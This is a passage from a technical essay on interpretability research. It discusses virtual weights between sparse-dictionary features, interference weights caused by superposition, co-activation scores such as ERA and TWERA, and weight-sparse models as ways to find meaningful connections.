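Because the lens relies on text, its scores are no longer input-invariant. Averaging can also hide an effect that depends on context. If a feature raises a token's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average score for that token is zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, and noisy in earlier layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* proposes a fix and reports fewer irrelevant tokens in those layers.

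All of these methods still describe a feature by vocabulary tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that some features, such as those that track position in the text, don't correspond naturally to words. If OpenAI's period neuron makes a capital letter more likely to come next, a logit projection could show that. If the neuron adds to a count of sentences, the projection would probably show nothing, because the count doesn't immediately affect the next word.

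### Using the labels of downstream features

The labels of downstream features could fill this gap. If the period feature had a strong virtual weight to a feature labeled "number of sentences so far", we could describe its role even though no token stands for it. Labels could also help describe attention. If the ten features that a query specialist attends to most all had labels about surnames, we could describe it as making the model attend to earlier surnames. Liu and Deng calculated the scores this would require, but used them to count specialists rather than label them.

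A system could build such labels by reversing the order WeightLens uses. It would first label features in the last layers from their logit projections, then label earlier features using the labels of the features they feed into. It would also need a counterpart to WeightLens's single-token test. For example, it could raise the earlier feature's activation on ordinary text and keep a downstream label only if the later feature responds.

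No published system appears to give an explainer the labels of downstream features, so the evidence that this would help is indirect. Output tokens improve descriptions, and removing certain features changes attention in ways that tokens don't describe. ADAG's output descriptions beat human-written ones, but they covered effects on output tokens rather than on labeled features. No one has tested whether an explainer given downstream labels would do better on the output test than one given only tokens.

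Labeling a feature by the neurons it feeds can also mislead. InceptionV1's car detector feeds dog neurons, so a system that inherited labels from downstream could easily have labeled it "dogs".

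## Why are many of the strongest connections meaningless?

Two features can have a large virtual weight between them and never affect each other. This is probably why WeightLens found a strong connection from a feature for FAQ pages to one for insects. A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, and any overlap between a decoder vector and an encoder vector is a virtual weight. Training reduces the overlaps that hurt the model's predictions, but it does little to reduce an overlap between two features that are never active on the same text, however large it is. Researchers call the resulting useless or harmful weights "interference weights".

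### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose three upstream features write to a stream with only two dimensions, and each should activate its own partner in the next layer. The best the model can do is to space the features' directions 120 degrees apart and have each partner read its own feature's direction. The three intended virtual weights are then 1, and the other six are −0.5, the dot product of two unit vectors 120 degrees apart.

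If only A is active, at 1, its partner receives 1 and the other two receive −0.5, which their ReLUs turn into zero, so the unwanted weights do no harm. If A and B are both at 1, their partners receive only 0.5 each. If all three are at 1, their outputs cancel exactly and, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, the stream looks the same as if none were active. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Someone reading the weights would find six inhibitory connections that have no purpose.

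The unwanted overlap has a minimum size. For d vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with d greater than m,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d\,(d-m)}{m} .$$

The bound follows from the d-by-d table of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them can be nonzero. The squared entries of the table add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, which gives d²/m, and subtracting the diagonal's contribution of d leaves d²/m − d. In the example, d is 3 and m is 2, so the minimum is 1.5, which is the sum of the squares of the six weights of −0.5.

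Gemma-2-2B has a residual stream of 2,304 numbers and transcoders with 16,384 features per layer. If each downstream feature read the direction of one upstream feature, the root mean square of the unwanted weights would be at least 0.019. The model could concentrate the overlap between features in fewer pairs, but couldn't eliminate it. More generally, only 75 million encoder and decoder entries determine all of the roughly 268 million virtual weights between two such layers, so the model can't set each weight separately.

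### What chance alone produces

Random directions overlap only slightly more than directions arranged to overlap as little as possible. The dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√m. With 2,304 dimensions, that is 1/48, or about 0.021.

Suppose one downstream feature's encoder vector and 16,384 upstream decoder vectors all have length 1 and point in random directions. The typical virtual weight between the downstream feature and an upstream one is about 0.02 in size, and the largest, positive or negative, is about 0.09. As in the earlier estimate, about 22 upstream features would pass the WeightLens cutoff of 3, though none is related to the downstream feature. A real connection with a weight of 0.05 would rank behind about 130 random ones.

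A wider stream would make real connections stand out more, but just as many chance connections would pass. Quadrupling the width halves both the random weights and their standard deviation, so the same 22 or so still have a z-score above 3. A larger dictionary would let more chance connections pass, about 13,500 for 10 million random features.

### Where real features depart from randomness

Some differences between real features and random vectors make the strongest weights even less reliable. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling* (2025) compared each decoder vector in several SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with its nearest neighbor, and found that the neighbors were much more similar than random vectors would be. Two upstream features with similar decoder vectors have similar virtual weights to everything downstream, so if one has a large weight to some feature by accident, the other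 probably does too. Several related features at the top of a list may therefore be weaker evidence than they appear, because a single accident could have put them all there.

Frequent features seem to have less interference than rare ones. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small models to store many features of different frequencies in few dimensions, and the more frequent features tended to overlap less with the others. This makes sense because an overlap with a common feature causes errors more often. If the same is true of language models, the weights of rare features are the least trustworthy.

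Most importantly, training can leave large weights between features that are never active together, because those weights don't increase the model's loss. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small model on two sets of 100 features, with features from only one set active on any input. Weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative.

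Something similar seems to happen in a real language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) checked the connections of 1,000 features in an 18-layer model over about 150 million tokens of text, and counted a connection as unused if its two features were never active together. Even among connections with positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were unused. Some of these might matter on text outside the sample, and the paper calls the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Unused connections with negative weights are harder to interpret, because strong inhibition may be what keeps the two features from being active together.

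Features can also be related without having decoder vectors that point in similar directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested this on nine SAE features, three each for colors, days and temperature. Decoder vector similarity did not separate the three groups, but how often the features were active together separated them well.

### Is interference really an accident?

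If interference weights are accidents, training the same model again should produce different ones. Olah's team tested this by training a toy model twice from different random starts. The model passed 100 features through 20 dimensions and was trained to reproduce them. The weights that the task requires were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

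In that toy model, the required weights were also larger than most of the interference weights, so a size cutoff would have separated the two fairly well. A harder version had 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of required connections, and its real and interference weights overlapped in size. The same overlap had appeared in an earlier language model, in a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text).

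Interference can be defined as the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have if the model could set every weight separately. Alternatively, a whole weight can be counted as interference if removing it doesn't increase the model's loss. The first definition may be closer to the intuitive idea, but the second is easier to apply to a trained language model.

### Writing out every weight of a small language model

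Turner and colleagues used the second definition to look for interference weights in their one-layer language model, which they trained on about 98 million tokens of English and code. The model has four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It has no normalization and no bias terms, so each virtual weight is an exact product of matrices. They replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added back the transcoder's error separately.

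The model's inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text. Connecting these inputs, the transcoder features and the logits gives six families of virtual weights:

| Family | What each weight connects | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | The current token or position to a possible next token | 21.0 |
| Features to logits | A transcoder feature to a possible next token | 16.8 |
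| Tokens to features | The current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 |
| Tokens to logits through attention | A token or position that a head attends to, to a possible next token | 83.9 |
| Tokens to features through attention | A token or position that a head attends to, to a transcoder feature | 83.9 |
| Query–key | Two tokens or positions, affecting how much one attends to the other | 104.9 |

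The original model has about 2.9 million parameters, and the six families have 331 million weights, more than 100 times as many.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predicted probabilities would change, on average, without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of token j, it is

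$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where s is the activation of the source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token j, and the average is over a large amount of text.

A large weight can have almost no effect if other parts of the model have already made its target token very unlikely. Suppose w is 2 and its source is active on one token in a thousand, with an activation of 1. If the model gives the target token a probability of 10% in those places, the effectiveness is about 0.0002. If the probability is one in a million, the effectiveness is about 90,000 times lower.

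Effectiveness doesn't show whether the change is for the better. Helpfulness does, because it is the average increase in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. For the same kind of weight, it is

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big],$$

where t is the token that actually comes next, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if that token is j and 0 otherwise. In the 10% example, the weight adds about 0.09 to the loss each time token j turns out to be wrong, and saves about 1.91 each time it is right. It helps on average if token j is right more than about 4.5% of the time. If token j never follows the source, a positive weight can only do harm.

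Turner's team computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. Effectiveness gives similar results to earlier averages such as expected residual attribution (ERA). Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to calculate for weights that don't lead directly to the logits, so they estimated it for the whole model from random samples of weights.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The clearest case of interference involves the word ACETYLCHOLINE in the training text, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" is to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse.

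This example is more convincing than an odd connection between two features. If a feature for insects seems to depend on one for FAQ pages, either label could be wrong, or the transcoder could have mixed two meanings. This connection is between two vocabulary tokens, which rules out both explanations. If the model could set this weight independently of its other weights, nothing in training would push it to be large.

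This weight is also nearly harmless, because other parts of the model push "utions" down far enough to make the weight's effectiveness about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top few. "T" came first, "E" came second, and the rest of the top few were also plausible continuations in capital letters.

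Nothing in the weights alone sets "utions" apart. The weights from "IN" are roughly normally distributed, as random overlaps would be, and their median size is about a third of the largest, so none lies far outside the spread of the rest, as a meaningful weight might. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) looks for such extremes in neurons' token scores using kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from a few extreme values. The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" varies far more than their size, over ten orders of magnitude, and its median is 10,000 times below the maximum.

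### When the largest weights make sense

Some lists of large weights are informative. The same model has a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights go to the East Asian full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights go to tokens such as "European" and "fran". The largest weights are also quite effective, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

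Another feature responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. These connections are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some harmful connections remain among the helpful ones near the top.

A label based on the largest weights would be right for the Chinese feature and wrong for the French one. Someone who knew only the weights might notice that Arabic tokens and French word endings don't fit together, or might conclude that the feature detects foreign languages in general. Interference weights are easiest to spot when they look absurd, but some will look reasonable by chance.

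### A feature explained by what inhibits it

The largest positive weights can mislead for reasons other than interference. Feature 1254 is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in repeated declarations in languages such as Java and C#. Yet its weight from the newline token is only weakly positive, and its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A researcher who read only the largest weights would probably conclude that the feature tracks position.

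The position weights matter little because position also reaches the feature through attention, and that input almost exactly cancels the direct one. Their sum is nearly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

Most of the remaining input comes through attention from earlier code tokens, such as "public" and ");". But spaces and other whitespace tokens attend to much the same tokens as newlines do, so this input can't explain why the feature prefers newlines. It prefers them because the other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative direct weights, which keep the feature inactive or only weakly active on those tokens.

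Suppose, using invented numbers, that the feature activates when its input reaches 10, and that attention supplies 11 at both a newline and a space in the same code. The newline's direct weight is +0.2, so the total is 11.2 and the feature activates. The space's direct weight is −5, so the total is 6 and it doesn't. The feature picks out newlines because other tokens inhibit it, while newlines themselves excite it only slightly.

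A method like WeightLens, which looks for unusually large positive weights, would miss this. So would an attribution graph for a prompt where the feature is active, because the feature is inactive on the tokens that keep it off. A simple attribution gives a weight no credit if its target is inactive, so for weights into features, Turner's team calculated what the activation would have been without the weight.

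Sorting by effectiveness or helpfulness brought the newline and the negative whitespace weights to the top, but the researchers still needed the inputs from attention to understand the feature. A good label would be something like "newline after code declarations, blocked by other whitespace", which a list of tokens that excite the feature could not provide.

### How common is interference in this model?

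Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so effectiveness separates them better than size does. Among 1,111 weights sampled from all six families, the least effective had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were mixed, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Most weights make little difference. The researchers removed them in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text, where the full model's loss is about 3.38 nats (natural-log units):

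| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.01 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about 1% on average. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage at every level. But keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly.

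They also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% were helpful, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. Most of the effects were tiny, so these percentages exaggerate the damage from interference. In total, the helpful weights in the sample did about 13 times as much good as the harmful ones did harm.

### Why removing interference may not be enough

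Turner and colleagues concluded that, at least with these tokens and features, removing the interference won't leave a set of weights small enough for a person to read, though they had hoped it would. If nearly half of the 331 million weights are helpful, removing the rest still leaves more than 150 million, for a model with one layer. Even if we count only the weights whose benefit is statistically clear, tens of millions remain.

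They suspect that no other way of ranking the weights would do much better, and that the problem is the units the weights connect. Suppose the model has learned that a token that ends a word usually comes before one that starts a word. With 1,000 tokens of one kind and 2,000 of the other, this rule takes up to two million token-to-token weights, all of them helpful. If the units were "ends a word" and "starts a word", one connection would be enough.

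However, the count of helpful weights may overstate how many the model needs, because the researchers removed weights one at a time. For example, the newline feature receives position inputs both directly and through attention, and these balance each other. Removing only the direct weights would upset that balance, so they could look helpful, even though removing both inputs together would change much less. The researchers acknowledge that removing several weights at once can have effects that their measurements don't predict.

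The number of weights we have to read also depends on how much of the benefit we want to keep. From their sample, they estimated that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% provide 99%. The smaller set would contain about 8 million weights, which is far fewer than 150 million but still nearly three times the size of the original model.

A better ranking may also be possible. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which weights to keep by testing them together. On a toy model of interference with 128 features, its ranking produced a reduced model with a lower loss than the full one, while other methods struggled. This is some evidence against the researchers' suspicion about rankings, but a toy model with a known pattern of connections is a much easier case than a language model.

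The one-layer study is strong evidence that interference exists in trained language models, since a single clear case like "utions" is enough. It is much weaker evidence about how common interference is elsewhere, because the model's residual stream has only 256 dimensions, its loss was still falling when training stopped, and some of its transcoder features have several meanings. Larger models have wider streams, which should make accidental overlaps smaller, but they also have many more features. No one has measured helpfulness across the weights of a large model, because that would take too much compute.

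The pessimistic conclusion matters less for labeling features than for reading a whole model. Labeling a feature requires only the few connections that best explain it, and the most effective weights in this model were usually helpful and easy to interpret. But finding them required hundreds of millions of tokens of text, so the labels would not come from the weights alone.

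## How can meaningful connections be separated from the rest?

A feature in a large dictionary has virtual weights to millions of others, most of which are irrelevant to any one task. The simplest remedy is to look at fewer features, such as only those active on one kind of text, which removes most of the pairs that never interact. Other methods rank connections by how often their features are active together, or change the training so that few connections form. All of these methods use data, so they lose some of the appeal of interpreting a feature from its weights alone.

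### One domain at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tried this with addition. They used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. For the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features. They left the virtual weights between these features unchanged.

Having fewer features helps even if the remaining ones have as much random overlap as before. By the earlier estimate for random vectors, a feature connected to 10 million others has about 13,500 chance connections with a z-score above 3, while a feature connected to 2,931 others has about four.

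Addition also allows unusually exact labels. The team plotted each feature's activation on a 100-by-100 grid with one cell for every prompt, so the plot fully describes when the feature is active in this domain. Given these plots, most of the remaining connections made sense. Features that detect one of the two numbers feed "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup features for 6 plus 9 and 7 plus 8 both feed features for answers ending in 5.

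There is a mathematical reason to expect the lookup features. Suppose a feature's input is f(a) + g(b), where f depends only on the first number and g only on the second, and the feature fires when the total is positive. If it fires on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, then

$$\big[f(1) + g(4)\big] + \big[f(2) + g(3)\big] > 0 .$$

Rearranging the same four terms gives the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of those inputs must be positive too, so the feature also fires on a sum of 4 or 6. This means a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs a step in between. The weights show such a step, which is better evidence than connections that merely look sensible.

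However, the restriction doesn't remove all interference. A feature for first numbers near 10 and a feature for first numbers near 90 could both be on the list, but they would never be active on the same prompt, so any weight between them would be unused. The cutoff can also remove real features. A feature for a sum of exactly 5 would be dropped because only six prompts have that sum, while a feature for a sum of 95 would stay because it would be active on 96 prompts.

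The bigger drawback is that the resulting label covers only one domain. A feature that is active on addition might also be active on dates or page numbers, and the restricted list leaves out the connections that matter there. Most domains are also harder to define than two-digit addition. Ameisen's team had some success elsewhere, for example with features for harmful requests, whose inputs included features for specific categories of harm. But they mostly found the connections between features hard to understand without a particular prompt.

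### Weighting connections by co-activation

To cover all domains at once, we can keep every feature and multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. *Circuit Tracing* defines two such scores. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are their activations, the expected residual attribution is

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(z_j > 0)\, z_i\big]\; V_{ij} ,$$

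where the average is over all tokens in a large body of text. ERA is the average contribution that feature i makes to feature j through the residual stream, counting only tokens where feature j is active. Dunefsky's team had used a similar average in the GPT-2 counts described earlier.

ERA treats a token where feature j is barely active the same as one where it is strongly active. This is a drawback, because a feature's weak activations often have little to do with its main meaning. The target-weighted form (TWERA) counts each token in proportion to feature j's activation:

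$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i\, z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\; V_{ij} .$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a target feature is active on ten, with an activation of 8 on two of them and 1 on the other eight. Five upstream features have connections to it:

| Upstream feature | Virtual weight | Activation | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 4 on the target's two strong tokens | 0.0040 | 1.33 |
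| Q | 0.2 | 3 on the target's eight weak tokens | 0.0048 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.05 | 20 on every token in the text | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| S | 0.9 | Active only where the target is not | 0 | 0 |
| T | −0.9 | Active only where the target is not | 0 | 0 |

S has the largest positive weight but never contributes to the target's activity, so both scores remove it. ERA ranks Q above P because Q is active on more of the target's tokens, while TWERA ranks P well above Q because P is active where the target activates most strongly.

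Ameisen's team showed the effect on a feature that makes the 18-layer model say the name of a game. When they sorted its connections by virtual weight, many of the strongest were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA gave a list with many more interpretable connections. This list kept the two most interpretable connections from the first, with another "say a game name" feature and a feature for ultimate frisbee, and dropped many unrelated ones. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't give the number of interpretable connections in either list.

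### How much of the work does the data do?

A list can become more readable even if the weights contribute little to it. Features about games tend to be active on the same text, so a list of the features most often active alongside "say a game name" would probably look sensible even if we replaced all the virtual weights with random numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores. TWERA therefore changes which connections count as important, as well as removing large useless ones.

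R's weight is a tenth of P's, but its TWERA is three quarters as high and its ERA is the highest of all. These scores are misleading. R is equally active on every token, so it adds the same amount to the target's input everywhere and can't explain why the target is active on those ten tokens. More generally, if two features are active independently of each other, then $\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,\mathbb{E}[z_j]$ and the TWERA is the virtual weight times feature i's average activation. A feature that is active almost everywhere can therefore get a high score without being specifically related to the target.

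Suppose the target would have fired on another 50 tokens if T hadn't suppressed it. T is then essential to understanding the target, but its score is zero, the same as the irrelevant S, because T and the target are never active together. The score is slightly more accurate for a feature that only weakens the target, but TWERA still gives little weight to the tokens where that feature has weakened the target most.

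Real models have connections like this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen's team found that features for well-known people and things suppress features for being unable to answer a question. This suppression is why the model doesn't decline to answer when it reads the name Michael Jordan. A ranking by co-activation would tend to drop this connection because the suppression keeps the two kinds of features from being active together. The newline feature in the one-layer model would cause the same problem, although the effectiveness measure from Turner's team picked up its inhibitory connections.

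### A test on image models

To tell whether the weights add anything to co-activation, we need to compare the combined score with each part alone. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, made this comparison in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches much as a language model processes tokens. They trained cross-layer transcoders with 6,144 features per layer on three models. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, DINO on images alone, and an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) on labeled images.

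Their score is simpler than ERA because it ignores how strongly the features are active:

$$\hat{w}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(z_i > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(z_j > 0)\big]\; V_{ij} .$$

They picked 50 random classes from ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and found the ten upstream features with the highest scores for each class. They fixed those features at their average activation and measured how often the model still classified images correctly. They repeated the test with the ten features that had the highest raw weights, the ten with the highest co-activation, and random features. The table gives the mean accuracy, so a lower number means the chosen features mattered more.

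| | Unchanged model | Random features | Raw weights | Co-activation alone | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The reweighted connections, which combine raw weights with co-activation, were best at finding important features in all three models, and by a wide margin in CLIP. In CLIP, accuracy fell by 12 points with raw weights, 10 with co-activation and 38 with the combination, well above the sum of the other two. The supervised model shows the same pattern, with losses of 10, 8 and 26 points. In DINO, the combination lowered accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the other two together. Raw weights alone also did slightly better than co-activation alone in every model, so co-activation doesn't fully account for the combination's results in these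 models.

The gaps between raw weights and co-activation are only 2 to 5 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. Removing random features changed accuracy by 3 to 6 points and even improved it for CLIP, so I wouldn't conclude much from the smaller gaps. The large drop for CLIP is hard to explain as noise.

The test also removes whole features rather than connections. A feature can help the model recognize school buses through other connections, even if its connection to a particular downstream feature doesn't matter. Removing only that connection would be a stricter test. The test measures whether reweighted connections find features the model depends on, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether those connections produce better labels.

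### Rare connections that matter

Discarding connections between features that are rarely active together could remove useful information. In the same study, Chen and colleagues used these connections to look for spurious correlations, which are cues that a model relies on even though they don't belong to the class. For each class, they took the feature with the most influence on the class score and looked for upstream features with a large raw weight to it but little co-activation with it on images of that class.

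Looking for connections with a large weight but little co-activation turned up a graffiti feature for freight cars and a bird feeder feature for hummingbirds. Earlier work on the same image classes had identified both as spurious cues. If graffiti on a wall pushes the model toward "freight car", the connection is real, and someone auditing the model would want to know about it. But interference can also produce a large weight with little co-activation, so we can't use these two numbers alone to distinguish it from a rare shortcut.

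We could test connections by experiment. For example, we could activate the graffiti feature on images without trains and see whether the freight car feature responds. This wouldn't require the two features to occur together in ordinary data, but each connection would need a separate run, and a response might be a side effect of an activation that never arises naturally. WeightLens does a check of this kind that takes little compute when it runs the model on single tokens.

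### Training transcoders with few connections

Another option is to make the unwanted connections disappear during training. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Jacob Drori trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a model with six layers, while also learning which of their features should be connected. Each virtual weight has a switch that is either on or off:

$$z_j = f\Big(\sum_i M_{ij}\, V_{ij}\, z_i\Big), \qquad M_{ij} \in \{0, 1\},$$

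where f is the feature's activation function (leaving out biases, attention and normalization). Training penalizes the number of switches that are on, so a connection survives only if it reduces the reconstruction error enough to be worth its cost. A negative weight can survive as easily as a positive one, which avoids the trouble that ERA and TWERA have with inhibition.

The switches are the same for every input. To keep the dictionaries close to the original model, Drori also ran them without the switches during training and penalized differences between the two versions. The attention patterns still came from the original model, so the method doesn't explain where the model attends.

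As expected, allowing more connections lowered the reconstruction error, and many of the connections looked sensible. For example, a feature for biographies, especially passages about education, traced back to features for words like "university" and "faculty". Others made less sense. One feature was active on tokens that follow a "y", but one of its strongest inputs was a feature for tokens that follow words such as "digital" and "visual".

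The surviving connections could still be too many to read. A feature for capitalized words after "of" kept 169 upstream connections, most of them to features for "of" in slightly different contexts. A single feature for "of" would have been enough, but the dictionary didn't contain one. Learning which connections to keep doesn't help much when the dictionary splits a simple idea into too many features.

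Many features in the experiment stopped activating during training, and the reconstruction error was high even with all the switches on. There is a switch for every pair of features, so memory use grows with the square of the dictionary's width. Drori doubted that these connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs, but hadn't made the comparison. He expected clear gains only for features with fewer than about 20 connections.

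Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate steps, as they may have in the Copenhagen example. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* confirmed this on a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produced the same behavior. Weighting by co-activation can't detect this, because the transcoder does use these connections, even though the model doesn't.

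### Training the model itself with few weights

We can avoid transcoder error by training a language model whose own weights are sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

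This addresses the cause of interference. As a rough illustration, suppose each neuron writes to two randomly chosen numbers of the 2,000 in the residual stream and reads from another random two. About one pair of neurons in 500 would have a number in common, and the virtual weight for all the others would be exactly zero. With ordinary dense vectors, nearly every pair has some overlap.

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do the task with everything else held at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models with similar overall prediction quality.

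The circuit for closing strings has nine connections, few enough to describe in full. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another's activation has opposite signs for single and double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type, so the model predicts a matching mark.

For labeling neurons from their weights, the more useful number is how many connections these components have in total, including those outside the circuit. Gao and colleagues counted 41 for the string circuit and were optimistic that someone could understand it without examples of the task. A circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string has 100. One that counts nested brackets has 283, plus another 1,217 from components that the researchers left out of their explanation. They doubted that anyone could trace these last two circuits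 from the weights alone. They found all three circuits by starting from a task.

The explanation of the bracket circuit led to a correct prediction. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging over the preceding tokens, which suggests that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model makes this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability.

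Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to use the other kind of quotation mark. If this worked more widely, the sparse model's few connections could help explain an ordinary model, but so far the evidence covers only two behaviors in a four-layer model.

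### Small circuits can be wrong

A small, readable circuit may not be what the model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the experiment on two-layer models trained on children's stories. He mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, then looked for ways the method for extracting them could fail.

He first used the method to look for a circuit for a nonsense task, following a sentence about a girl with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is". No model would learn this from stories, yet the method found a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and other small components) that was more than 95% accurate. The real task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. So the method can assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

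Some nodes also changed their meaning, which is more worrying for labels. One node was active on male names with a positive sign in the full model, but on female names with a negative sign in the extracted circuit. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. A label based on the circuit would have been wrong in both cases.

The circuits could also behave differently on new sentences. Drori extracted them using sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two names always have different genders. A circuit can get these right by matching the gender of the first name, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Many of the 77 circuits that passed the accuracy cutoff did rely on it, and failed on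 almost all of the same-gender sentences.

Some of this may be because Drori set the nodes outside the circuit to zero, which he did to get smaller circuits. Gao's team had set them to their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits. He blames the extraction method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. I think that distinction matters here, because we can label a neuron by reading all of its nonzero weights in the full model, without extracting a circuit. The string circuit's 41 connections are few enough for that, but the bracket circuit probably has too many.

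### What stays the same for every input?

ERA and TWERA multiply the virtual weight by a factor computed from the data. Activations are never negative, so neither is this factor, and the sign of the weight still controls whether the connection excites or inhibits its target. The data determines how high the connection ranks and whether it is counted at all.

The ranking can change with the choice of text. If P in the earlier example were active on only one of the target's two strong tokens, its weight would still be 0.5, but its TWERA would fall from 1.33 to 0.67, below R's score of 1.00.

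The scores also don't work for features that are never active in the sample, because ERA is zero for all their connections and TWERA divides by zero. Relying on the scores therefore loses one of the clearest advantages of reading the weights, which is that a logit projection exists even for dead features.

Restricting the features to one domain keeps more of that advantage. We use prompts to choose the features, but we compute the strength of every connection between them from the weights. Learned switches also give connections that are the same for every input after training, although training on different text could have switched on different ones. This dependence on text is less of a drawback because the weights of the model and the transcoder also came from training on text. With switches or sparse weights, we don't have to collect new statistics to label a feature, which is what matters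 in practice.

Further progress may have to come from outside Anthropic's interpretability team, which has done much of this work. Ameisen's team left TWERA's problems with tiny weights and inhibition to future research at Anthropic. In December 2026, however, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding models' mechanisms. Over the previous year, it had shifted toward research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words.

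## What can connections say about features that depend on context?

The citation feature from the blind studies is active on a semicolon, mostly when the right words come before it. Its weights can link it to surnames, years and brackets, but they can't show whether a given text contains these, or whether attention will carry information about them to the semicolon. Golimblevskaia and colleagues built CircuitLens for features like this one. It measures connections on real text and uses them to find the words that made the feature active.

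### What attention changes

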